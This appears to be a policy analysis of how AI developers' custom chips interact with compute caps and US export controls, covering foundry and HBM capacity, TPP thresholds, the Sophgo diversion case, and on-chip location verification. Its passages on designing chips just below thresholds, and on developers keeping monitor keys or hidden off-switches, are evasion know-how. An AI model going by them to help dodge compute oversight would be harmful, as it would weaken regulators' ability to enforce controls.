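TSMC makes both OpenAI's Jalapeño and Nvidia's Rubin on its 3 nm production lines. Jalapeño's single die has 23% less peak speed than each of Rubin's two dies, so if the dies are about the same size, a wafer of Jalapeño chips has about 23% less peak computing power. Jalapeño may still do as much useful work per wafer, because OpenAI designed it to spend less time waiting for data. Making Jalapeño instead of Rubin could therefore slightly raise or lower the world's total computing power.

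To illustrate the effect of a control, suppose factories can make 100 batches of AI wafers a year. Each batch provides 1 unit of computing power if it is made into GPUs and 0.8 if it is made into custom chips. Without a control, one developer would buy 50 batches of GPUs and all other buyers combined would buy the other 50.

| Situation | The developer | Everyone else | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 50 | 50 | 100 |
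| GPU cap of 30 on the developer only; others buy the spare GPUs | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Same cap; the developer uses the 20 spare batches for custom chips | 46 | 50 | 96 |
| GPU cap of 30 on both | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Same cap; the developer uses all 40 spare batches for custom chips | 62 | 30 | 92 |

When the cap applies only to the developer, its custom chips recover 16 of the 20 units it lost. Making them takes wafers from other buyers, and the world ends up with 4 units fewer than if the developer had obeyed the cap. The cap has therefore mostly failed if the government wants to slow this developer. If the government wants to limit the world total, the custom chips do not set it back, but the cap itself never reduced that total.

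When the cap applies to everyone, custom chips bring the world total back up from 60 to 92. The developer also ends up with 12 more units than it would have had without any control, because it takes over the wafers that the other buyers gave up. That is a bad result for a rule meant to treat developers equally, and it would give every capped developer a strong reason to have a chip ready before its rivals do.

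### When custom chips would add to the total

TSMC would give any wafers freed by the control first to companies with a finished design, because it wouldn't leave its lines idle for two years while a developer designed a chip. Google, for example, could order more TPUs. Nvidia would also look for buyers the control didn't cover, and if it found enough, little capacity would be freed.

AI companies can also take capacity from other industries. At the costs given earlier, a $17,000 wafer holds enough good silicon for about 20 B200 GPUs, of which around 16 would survive packaging and sell for about $400,000 in total. A company that needs AI chips could therefore pay several times the usual wafer price with little effect on its total costs, which few phone makers could do. Apple's orders for new iPhones were filling TSMC's lines in the same quarter as the AI orders. If custom chips displaced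 phone processors instead of GPUs, total AI computing power would rise.

Manufacturing capacity can grow over several years because customers can pay for new factories. A developer adds to the total if it pays for a production line that nobody would otherwise have built. Intel cancelled factories in three countries and then ran out of capacity (James 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*). Some of its foundry customers are now considering buying shares in the company or paying in advance to secure future production (Shilov 2026, *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals*). Intel also plans to spend considerably more on new capacity.

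Intel could also shorten the packaging queue. Chen (2026) reports in *Intel reassigns global fabs, eyes early 14A and EMIB-T AI wins* that the company is expanding its own packaging methods, including EMIB and Foveros, alongside its 18A and 14A processes. But Nvidia, an investor in Intel, could use any new capacity itself.

Strict GPU controls might leave less factory capacity for custom chips to take over, because TSMC would probably build fewer factories if it expected to lose GPU orders for years.

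### Anthropic and OpenAI turn to Samsung

Samsung is the obvious source of capacity beyond TSMC. It is the only company that makes advanced processors and HBM and can package them together. Its new factory in Taylor, Texas, is due to start volume production in 2027, and 钟 reports that it may offer all three as a single service.

In early July 2026, Anthropic was discussing a chip with Samsung but hadn't decided what the chip would do or how powerful it would be, and could still drop the project (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*). Two weeks later, according to a Korean report relayed by 钟, Samsung had accepted an order for the chip on its 2 nm process. An order for a chip with no design can't be much more than a reservation, but reserving factory capacity early makes sense for a developer worried about supply.

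By October, HardverFokusz.hu's *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026) was describing a first batch of about 200,000 chips, with Broadcom handling the design. Each chip would do 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second on 1,300 watts, so the batch would equal about 400,000 H100s, or at most 40% of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

These specifications look doubtful because they imply 3.1 trillion operations per watt, barely better than the 2.8 trillion of Nvidia's H100, which launched in 2022 on a much older process. If they are right, Anthropic would gain very little from using a 2 nm node.

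According to the report, each chip would also have 192 or 288 gigabytes of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's B200. A B200 has 192 gigabytes, so 200,000 of Anthropic's chips would use as much memory as 200,000 to 300,000 B200s. Moving to Samsung's factory would therefore avoid the queue for TSMC wafers but not the queue for memory. If HBM limits the world's output of AI chips, the order displaces about as many GPUs as it would have at TSMC. Nvidia's newest GPUs use HBM4, so HBM3E may become easier to buy, unless memory makers convert their production lines to HBM4.

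Anthropic has an advantage in that queue because every major HBM supplier outside China owns part of it. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all invested in the company in May 2026. It is unclear whether their stakes will get Anthropic more memory, since all three have much larger customers to supply.

OpenAI's arrangement with Samsung is vaguer. In September 2026 the head of OpenAI's Korean office, Harrison Kim, spoke of "joint production and research on the next-generation chips we are developing" with Samsung, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* (2026). Kim didn't elaborate, and Samsung wouldn't confirm it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* takes this to mean OpenAI will use Samsung as a second source alongside TSMC. That is plausible, but Samsung had already signed a letter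 of intent to supply OpenAI with memory, and the "joint production" might be mainly memory.

Even if a second foundry has room, a developer that wants the same chip from both foundries has to repeat the physical layout and buy another $40 million set of masks. These costs are small for a company that spends billions on computing, and the second foundry gives it a fallback if it loses its place at TSMC.

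Samsung's spare capacity may not last. *Samsung Foundry comeback builds as Meta, Anthropic weigh chip deals* (Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that Samsung's backlog of orders could approach 50 trillion won (about $33 billion). At its second-quarter revenue of $3.26 billion, that is two and a half years of work. Tesla and Apple are already customers, Google is considering Samsung for some of its TPUs, and Samsung has raised its prices at 5/4 nm and below. A developer that waited for a GPU control before approaching Samsung could face another long queue.

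### Older nodes and chips without HBM

A developer could avoid the most crowded factories by designing for an older node. *Moonwalk*, the 2017 study of chip design costs, argued that many data-centre accelerators should do this. Khazraee and colleagues modelled the same deep-learning accelerator at three nodes and compared it with an Nvidia K20X GPU:

| Node | Design cost | Watts per trillion operations a second | Total cost of the work compared with the GPU | Cheapest choice for a GPU bill of |
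|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | $3.3 million | 19.6 | 1/175 | $3 million to $326 million |
| 28 nm | $4.3 million | 7.4 | 1/397 | $326 million to about $2.9 billion |
| 16 nm | $8.6 million | 2.7 | 1/989 | Over about $2.9 billion |

Based on the costs in the table, moving from 28 nm to 16 nm adds $4.3 million to the design cost and saves about 0.15% of the GPU bill, so the move pays for itself once the bill reaches $2.9 billion.

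The 40 nm chip used seven times as much energy as the 16 nm chip, but this hardly mattered because it was already 175 times cheaper to use than a GPU. A small customer did best with the cheapest design. Khazraee and colleagues also pointed out that cheaper designs let a company update its chip more often as software changes, which is still a good reason to choose them.

The 2017 model's conclusion doesn't hold for today's frontier developers. They now spend many billions of dollars on GPUs, and at that scale the newest node is the better choice even under the 2017 model. GPUs have also improved so much at AI work that a custom chip no longer has a hundredfold advantage to make up for using an older node.

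Power use is another obstacle to making custom chips on older nodes. Suppose such a chip uses three times as much energy as a GPU for the same work. If buildings, power and networking make up 40% of the cost of a GPU cluster and grow in proportion to power use, they would cost 1.2 times as much as the whole GPU cluster, so the developer would spend more than it would on GPUs even if the custom chips were free. It would accept such a chip only under a ban or a tight quota, when the extra work is worth much more than it costs, and only if it had electricity to spare.

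Older nodes are best used for generating answers, because an older processor with modern HBM can do that work nearly as fast as a newer one, much as Nvidia's H20 can. This design saves advanced wafers, but a broad GPU control would free those anyway, and the chip still uses as much HBM as a GPU.

A developer could design a chip without HBM, but it would need thousands of them to run a large model. Groq built its first accelerator on a 14 nm process and kept a model's weights in 230 megabytes of on-chip memory, so it needed neither HBM nor advanced packaging. A model with 718 billion parameters, the size of Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, takes up 718 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Storing it would take more than 3,100 of Groq's chips, compared with four B200s. The extra chips would add speed, since the Groq system would produce answers much faster than the four GPUs, but the developer would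 need the full set before it could serve any customers.

Chips like these add to the world total because GPUs don't compete for the same inputs. But some older production lines are filling up, according to TrendForce figures carried by 金融界, and the memory shortage now covers ordinary memory as well as HBM. A developer would probably use older nodes only to supplement a larger supply of advanced chips, unless it had lost access to advanced foundries altogether, as Huawei has.

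### Could a developer own a factory?

Two of Elon Musk's companies, Tesla and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, are building a chip factory called Terafab in Grimes County, Texas. They plan to spend $16.8 billion at first, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). When construction started in August, Jin's *Началось строительство гигантского Terafab* (2026) reported that the total could reach $119 billion.

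Savings on wafers alone would not justify building such a factory. The two processor dies in a B200 cost about $900. If half of that were the foundry's profit, a developer with its own factory would save $450 per chip and would have to make 37 million chips to recover $16.8 billion. That is more high-end accelerators than the whole industry is forecast to ship in 2027.

A factory makes more sense for a developer that can't get enough chips at any reasonable price. If each additional chip earned $10,000 more than it cost to make and run, 1.7 million chips would repay the initial $16.8 billion, which is still more chips than Huawei expects to make in 2026.

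Even with enough money, a manufacturing process takes years to develop. Terafab will license Intel's 14A process, and Musk's team will build and run the plant, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). Intel was still developing 14A in July 2026. Its previous process, 18A, was slow to reach a product even in factories run by people with decades of experience. Terafab also plans to make memory and package chips on the same site, which would remove two other bottlenecks if it worked. Only Samsung makes HBM and leading-edge processors together at that scale.

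Builders had poured concrete foundations for Terafab, SpaceX and Tesla's chip factory, by late September (Jin, 2026, *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*). The first EUV machine should arrive from ASML in mid-2027, though it may sit idle until the building is ready (Tom's Hardware, *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*). Musk is aiming for volume production in the third quarter of 2028 but puts "big error bars" on the date (Reuters, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk*).

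Terafab's eventual target is to make enough chips each year to draw a terawatt of power. At 2 kilowatts per chip, that would be 500 million chips a year, about 19 times the industry's forecast for 2027. The target is a poor guide to what Terafab will make this decade.

Musk's companies are still buying GPUs. They want 13 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by the end of 2027, including a training cluster of 440,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. A GPU control that took effect in 2027 would affect them at least a year before their own factory could supply chips.

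Terafab may also serve companies other than its owners. Its managers have talked to TSMC, which won't license its technology but might help build and maintain the plant if it could rent some of the space. Musk has denied that TSMC will take over the project, but Shilov (2026), in *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*, reports that Musk raised the idea of subletting a cleanroom. TSMC could use that space to make GPUs for Nvidia.

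Even a developer that owns its factory has to buy equipment for it. Terafab has ordered machines from ASML in the Netherlands, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Musk says ASML and other suppliers have moved up their deliveries, so the 2028 date already depends on their cooperation.

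## Do existing and proposed rules cover custom chips?

US export rules already cover custom chips because their performance limits apply to both GPUs and ASICs. But the rules only restrict exports, so an American developer can design a chip and use it in the US without a licence. A domestic control would need a new law. On-chip mechanisms would be the hardest to extend to custom chips, because the developer would be designing the mechanisms that monitor it.

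### How the export rule measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, sorts controlled goods into numbered classes. Advanced AI chips fall into class 3A090, which relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Each step counts as two operations, so TPP is usually the advertised speed in trillions of operations a second times the number of bits in each input. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. Chip companies often advertise a doubled speed for calculations that skip zeros, but the doubling doesn't count toward TPP.

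The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor silicon in square millimetres. It catches designs that split a powerful processor into several small chips, each below the main threshold. Only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area, so adding cheap, old silicon to the package doesn't lower the density.

The present thresholds date from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

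| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 are exempt if nobody designed or marketed them for data centres. A custom chip designed for data centres is therefore not exempt, even if its owner never markets it.

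The formula gives these results for three Nvidia GPUs and two custom chips:

| Chip | Peak speed, trillions of operations a second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 (8-bit) | 2,368 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 |
| Google's seventh-generation TPU | 4,614 (8-bit) | 36,912 |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | 13,400 (4-bit) | 53,600 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 (4-bit) | 54,000 |

Jalapeño and the B300 have almost the same TPP, about eleven times the threshold. It would also be hard to argue that a custom chip is a different kind of product, because a note to 3A090, printed in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists GPUs, TPUs, neural processors and ASICs among the chips it covers.

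The rule uses a chip's theoretical maximum speed and assumes that this is the highest figure the manufacturer publishes. But a developer that keeps its chip for its own use may publish no figure, in which case BIS would have to rely on figures from the developer or its foundry.

Designers can also aim just below the thresholds. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs at least 750 square millimetres of silicon to keep its density below 3.2. Nvidia's H20 has about 814, which gives it a density of 2.9. Even so, in April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for the H20 and for other chips that matched its memory or connection speeds. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it. To restrict a similar custom chip from another company, officials would have to know that the chip existed and send that company its own letter.

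In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications case by case for exports to China of commercially available chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200. Google's seventh-generation TPU and Jalapeño exceed both limits. A chip made only for Alibaba would probably not qualify even if it were below both limits, because a chip's sales to China can't exceed half its US sales, and this chip would have no US sales. For Chinese buyers, the rule is therefore stricter on custom chips than on merchant GPUs.

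### Exports, but not use at home

The rules restrict exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, whether or not there is a sale. They apply, for example, if Google ships its own TPUs to its own data centre in Malaysia.

The rules don't apply in the same way when TSMC ships TPUs from Taiwan to Google in Iowa, because a shipment into the United States is not a re-export. Google can fill its American data centres with TPUs, and OpenAI can do the same with Jalapeño.

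Congress could reuse the TPP formula and the list of chip types in a domestic control, but it would have to apply them to making, owning or operating chips instead of exporting them.

### The Sophgo case

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a processor die made by TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered the dies as if they were for its own product. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

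TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, and Huawei obtained millions of dies, according to an August letter from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026). If Huawei obtained about 3 million, as RAND estimates, each die cost around $170. TSMC stopped working with some other customers over similar concerns and faces a possible penalty of $1 billion. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo and 15 other companies to its export blacklist.

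The order looked to TSMC like a small design company's order for a custom chip. The performance threshold already covered the finished product, but TSMC had to work out what that product was. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, but later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the threshold. A customer could also order a modest-looking die and have another company package it into a much faster product. Foundries couldn't always check, because some contracts stopped them from analysing a customer's design files, and a chip's speed is hard to judge from those files anyway.

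### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a controlled data-centre accelerator. They can overcome the presumption in two main ways.

- **A trusted designer.** BIS approved 33 companies at the start, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Broadcom. Other designers based in Taiwan or certain friendly countries could qualify as "authorized" if they gave the foundry information about themselves and their chips.
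- **A low transistor count.** The foundry, or one of 24 approved packaging companies, can confirm that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

The foundry can quickly estimate a die's maximum transistor count by multiplying its area by the transistor density of the process. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die of about 134 square millimetres can hold 30 billion. Accelerator dies are often six times that size. Many large server processors and networking chips also exceed 30 billion transistors, so their designers need to be on the trusted list or otherwise show that their chips are harmless.

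For authorized designers, the foundry must send BIS a quarterly report listing each chip's designer, name and quantity. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that these checks add to the foundry's existing duties. Foundries don't have to file the reports for approved designers, so BIS doesn't get these counts for the companies with the largest custom-chip programmes. That exemption makes sense in a rule against smuggling to China, but regulators enforcing a domestic control would need those companies' numbers most.

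OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the original list. Companies not on it can apply for approval, or may be able to rely on an approved design partner such as Broadcom. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for authorized designers to apply from April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer keeps authorized status for only 180 days after applying.

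For more than a year it was unclear whether the rule was still fully in force. It relied on a worldwide licence requirement from another January 2025 measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce that rule. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* took the announcement to cover the foundry rule too. Moolenaar called the foundry rule's status ambiguous, though as far as he knew TSMC and other foundries were still complying. BIS also extended the application deadline, which suggests it thought the rule was still in force.

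The November 2026 rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, kept the presumption about advanced chips, and gave designers in countries that need a licence fewer ways to overcome that presumption. The worldwide licence requirement is gone, so the presumption now seems to matter mainly where the destination or the customer's parent company triggers a licence requirement.

The parent company matters because a Chinese company could otherwise order a custom chip through a subsidiary in Singapore, for example. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said that the licence requirement covers companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries abroad. About a week later, two senators, one from each party, asked for tighter rules on foundries that make AI chips for such subsidiaries (Taipei Times, *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole*, 2026).

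### The November 2026 rule on data centres

Chinese companies could also avoid the chip controls by renting computing power through the cloud. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its export rules didn't cover this, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that exemption from 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to an overseas data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant amount as a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 325 seventh-generation TPUs or 224 Jalapeños.

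The rule covers custom chips because it applies to everything in class 3A090 except separate memory. Google would need a licence to send TPUs to its own overseas data centre if it planned to rent that much capacity there to Alibaba, even though it would not be selling the chips.

Splitting the chips between sites doesn't avoid the licence requirement if the sites share work over a network, because their TPP is added together. An operator that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips have arrived also needs a licence, and one that was already doing so has 90 days to get it. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

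The rule does not affect a developer that uses its custom chips only for itself and non-Chinese customers. It also appears not to cover a Chinese company renting computing power inside the United States, because it applies to chips going to overseas data centres.

### On-chip mechanisms

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would give Commerce 180 days to require that advanced chips have location verification before they are exported. Licence holders would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved, diverted or tampered with. The bill defines the chips by export class, so it would cover an exported TPU as well as an exported GPU. As introduced, it wouldn't cover a chip that stays in the United States.

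For location verification, the chip would answer a server's timed signal with a reply signed by a secret key. If the reply takes time t, the distance can't be more than

distance ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Someone who delays the reply can only make the chip look farther away. But anyone with a copy of the key can answer from a different machine near the server, so the test is only as good as the secrecy of the key.

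In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues proposed a more ambitious mechanism called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A secure processor would sit beside the accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure and check how the accelerator was used. The processor could enforce rules such as a limit on large training runs, and the parties to an agreement could approve updates to those rules over time. Every company that designs accelerators would have to cooperate, including those that don't sell them.

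#### Why custom chips are harder

A developer with a custom chip would specify its own monitor, write the software that runs it, and perhaps create the keys. It could keep copies of the keys or leave a hidden way to turn the monitor off. It could also weaken the monitor by mistake, just as Nvidia mistakenly released a driver that left out the company's limit on Ethereum mining.

A developer that never sells or exports its chips also gives regulators fewer chances to inspect them. Independent researchers can buy a GPU and take it apart, which is how TechInsights found the Sophgo dies, but they can't do this with a chip that isn't sold, such as Jalapeño.

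Reviewing one chip design also doesn't help much with reviewing the next, and every new generation needs another check. Checking the B300 covers millions of GPUs, whereas the same effort spent on OpenAI's first chip might cover 80,000.

### How a rule could still cover them

The simplest start would be a law requiring any data-centre accelerator above a certain total processing performance (TPP) to prove its location, whoever designed it. This would remove the legal advantage of a custom chip, though it wouldn't show that the method of proving location works.

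It also covers chips that pose little concern. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,285, above the main threshold. Exempting chips that aren't made for data centres would help gamers, but a university running weather models would still have to comply. A minimum for the whole site, like the 12 million in the November rule, would exempt most small users.

A domestic cap on total TPP would also leave room for custom chips designed like the H20, which has about eight times as much memory bandwidth per unit of TPP as an H100. Adding a bandwidth limit, as BIS did for the H200 licences, would help close this loophole.

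**Reporting by foundries** would show the government how many custom chips exist. Few foundries make advanced chips, so extending the quarterly reports to approved designers would add little administration. When BIS extended the designer deadline, it estimated that 20 additional approved designers would mean 385 hours of paperwork, or about 19 hours each. That estimate excludes legal advice and any orders held up while BIS decides.

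TSMC knows how many wafers it made and usually who received them, but not where the chips are running two years later. It also can't vouch for a monitor whose design files it may not be allowed to study. Foundry reports are therefore useful for enforcing a cap on quantity, but much less useful for supervising how a developer uses its chips.

**Independent review before production** deals with the monitor directly. Reviewers would have to see the design before tape-out, because fixing a flaw later could require a respin. The foundry could then confirm that the files it received match those the reviewers approved.

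If a review cost $5 million, or 1% of the cost of a first frontier chip, it would add about $60 per chip across 80,000 chips, or a dollar or two across several million TPUs. Delay would cost more. A developer that expects its chip to save $1 billion a year would lose $250 million if the review held it up for three months. Reviewers could avoid much of this delay by working during verification and layout, but they would need access to some of the company's most valuable secrets while the design was still changing.

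Developers could reduce the work by using a standard monitor from an outside supplier, much as they license memory interfaces. Reviewers would then check the monitor once and, for each chip, check only how it was connected. The regulator or supplier could hold the keys and countersign software updates. But a flaw in the monitor would affect every chip that used it.

None of this helps with chips already in service or close to tape-out. A new design takes two to four years to reach volume production, so a requirement passed in early 2027 might not cover most new custom chips until around 2030 unless developers could add the monitor outside the processor.

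**Inspection of data centres** doesn't depend on the chip being honest, and it works for old chips as well as new ones. Inspectors don't need to test every chip. If a fraction f of the chips lack a working monitor, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is about

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of a site's chips are faulty, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty chip. That chance is nearly the same whether the site has 10,000 chips or 500,000. If only 1% are faulty, inspectors need to sample about 300 for the same chance. They have to pick the chips themselves and have a reliable test for each one.

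Sampling can't cover a site that inspectors don't know exists, though foundry reports would help. If TSMC had delivered 200,000 chips and inspectors could find only 150,000, the developer would have to explain the rest. Inspections also disrupt work and risk exposing customers' data or model weights. They are harder to arrange abroad, where the United States would need the host country's permission.

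To enforce a domestic cap on computing power, foundry reports and site inspections would probably be enough, and cheaper than putting monitors in every chip design. On-chip mechanisms become more useful when the regulator wants to know what the chips are doing or can't send inspectors to the site.

### Would wider rules create rival supply chains?

The main drawback of wider coverage may be how restricted countries respond, rather than the burden on the companies it regulates. A country that can't freely buy Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs has a stronger reason to develop chips that avoid American technology altogether. Once it has its own designers, foundries and memory makers, a US licence requirement has much less effect on it.

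This has happened in another industry. After the United States put commercial satellites under its arms export rules in 1999, a European manufacturer, now Thales Alenia Space, developed satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts and sold some to China. The US government later found that some of the components were American. Avoiding American technology would be much harder for AI chips, because even TSMC depends on American machines and software.

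The reach of the November rule could encourage similar efforts. It covers American chips even after a company builds them into a foreign product, however small the American share of that product. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore have to wait for a licence that an American competitor in Malaysia doesn't need. Governments in those countries could reasonably ask whether they should depend on American chips.

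On-chip mechanisms can also make foreign governments distrust the chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had back doors, citing American proposals for location tracking. Nvidia denied that it had any. The accusation may have been partly tactical, but even governments that aren't hostile to the United States could object to a chip that Washington can monitor or control.

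The objection is weaker for China than for countries that still have a choice. Beijing was already trying to replace American chips, so covering TPUs as well as GPUs probably adds little to its motivation. Other countries would struggle to replace American chips soon because Huawei, the obvious alternative, can't meet demand even in China.

The risk is greater over ten years, and it depends on which part of the supply chain a rule restricts. If the rule restricts only GPUs, foreign developers can order custom chips from TSMC, and the United States keeps its influence over the foundry. If it also restricts foundry orders, their only remaining option is to build a foundry. That takes far longer and costs far more than ordering custom chips, but a foreign foundry would weaken every later American control.

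Much of this risk comes from restricting more countries, rather than more kinds of chip. Requiring licences for exports to Brazil gives it a reason to build a foundry even if the rule covers only GPUs, but a US law that counted Google's TPUs in Iowa towards a domestic cap would add little to that reason. The United States could avoid most of this risk by covering custom chips in its domestic rules and saving export restrictions for the buyers it is most worried about.
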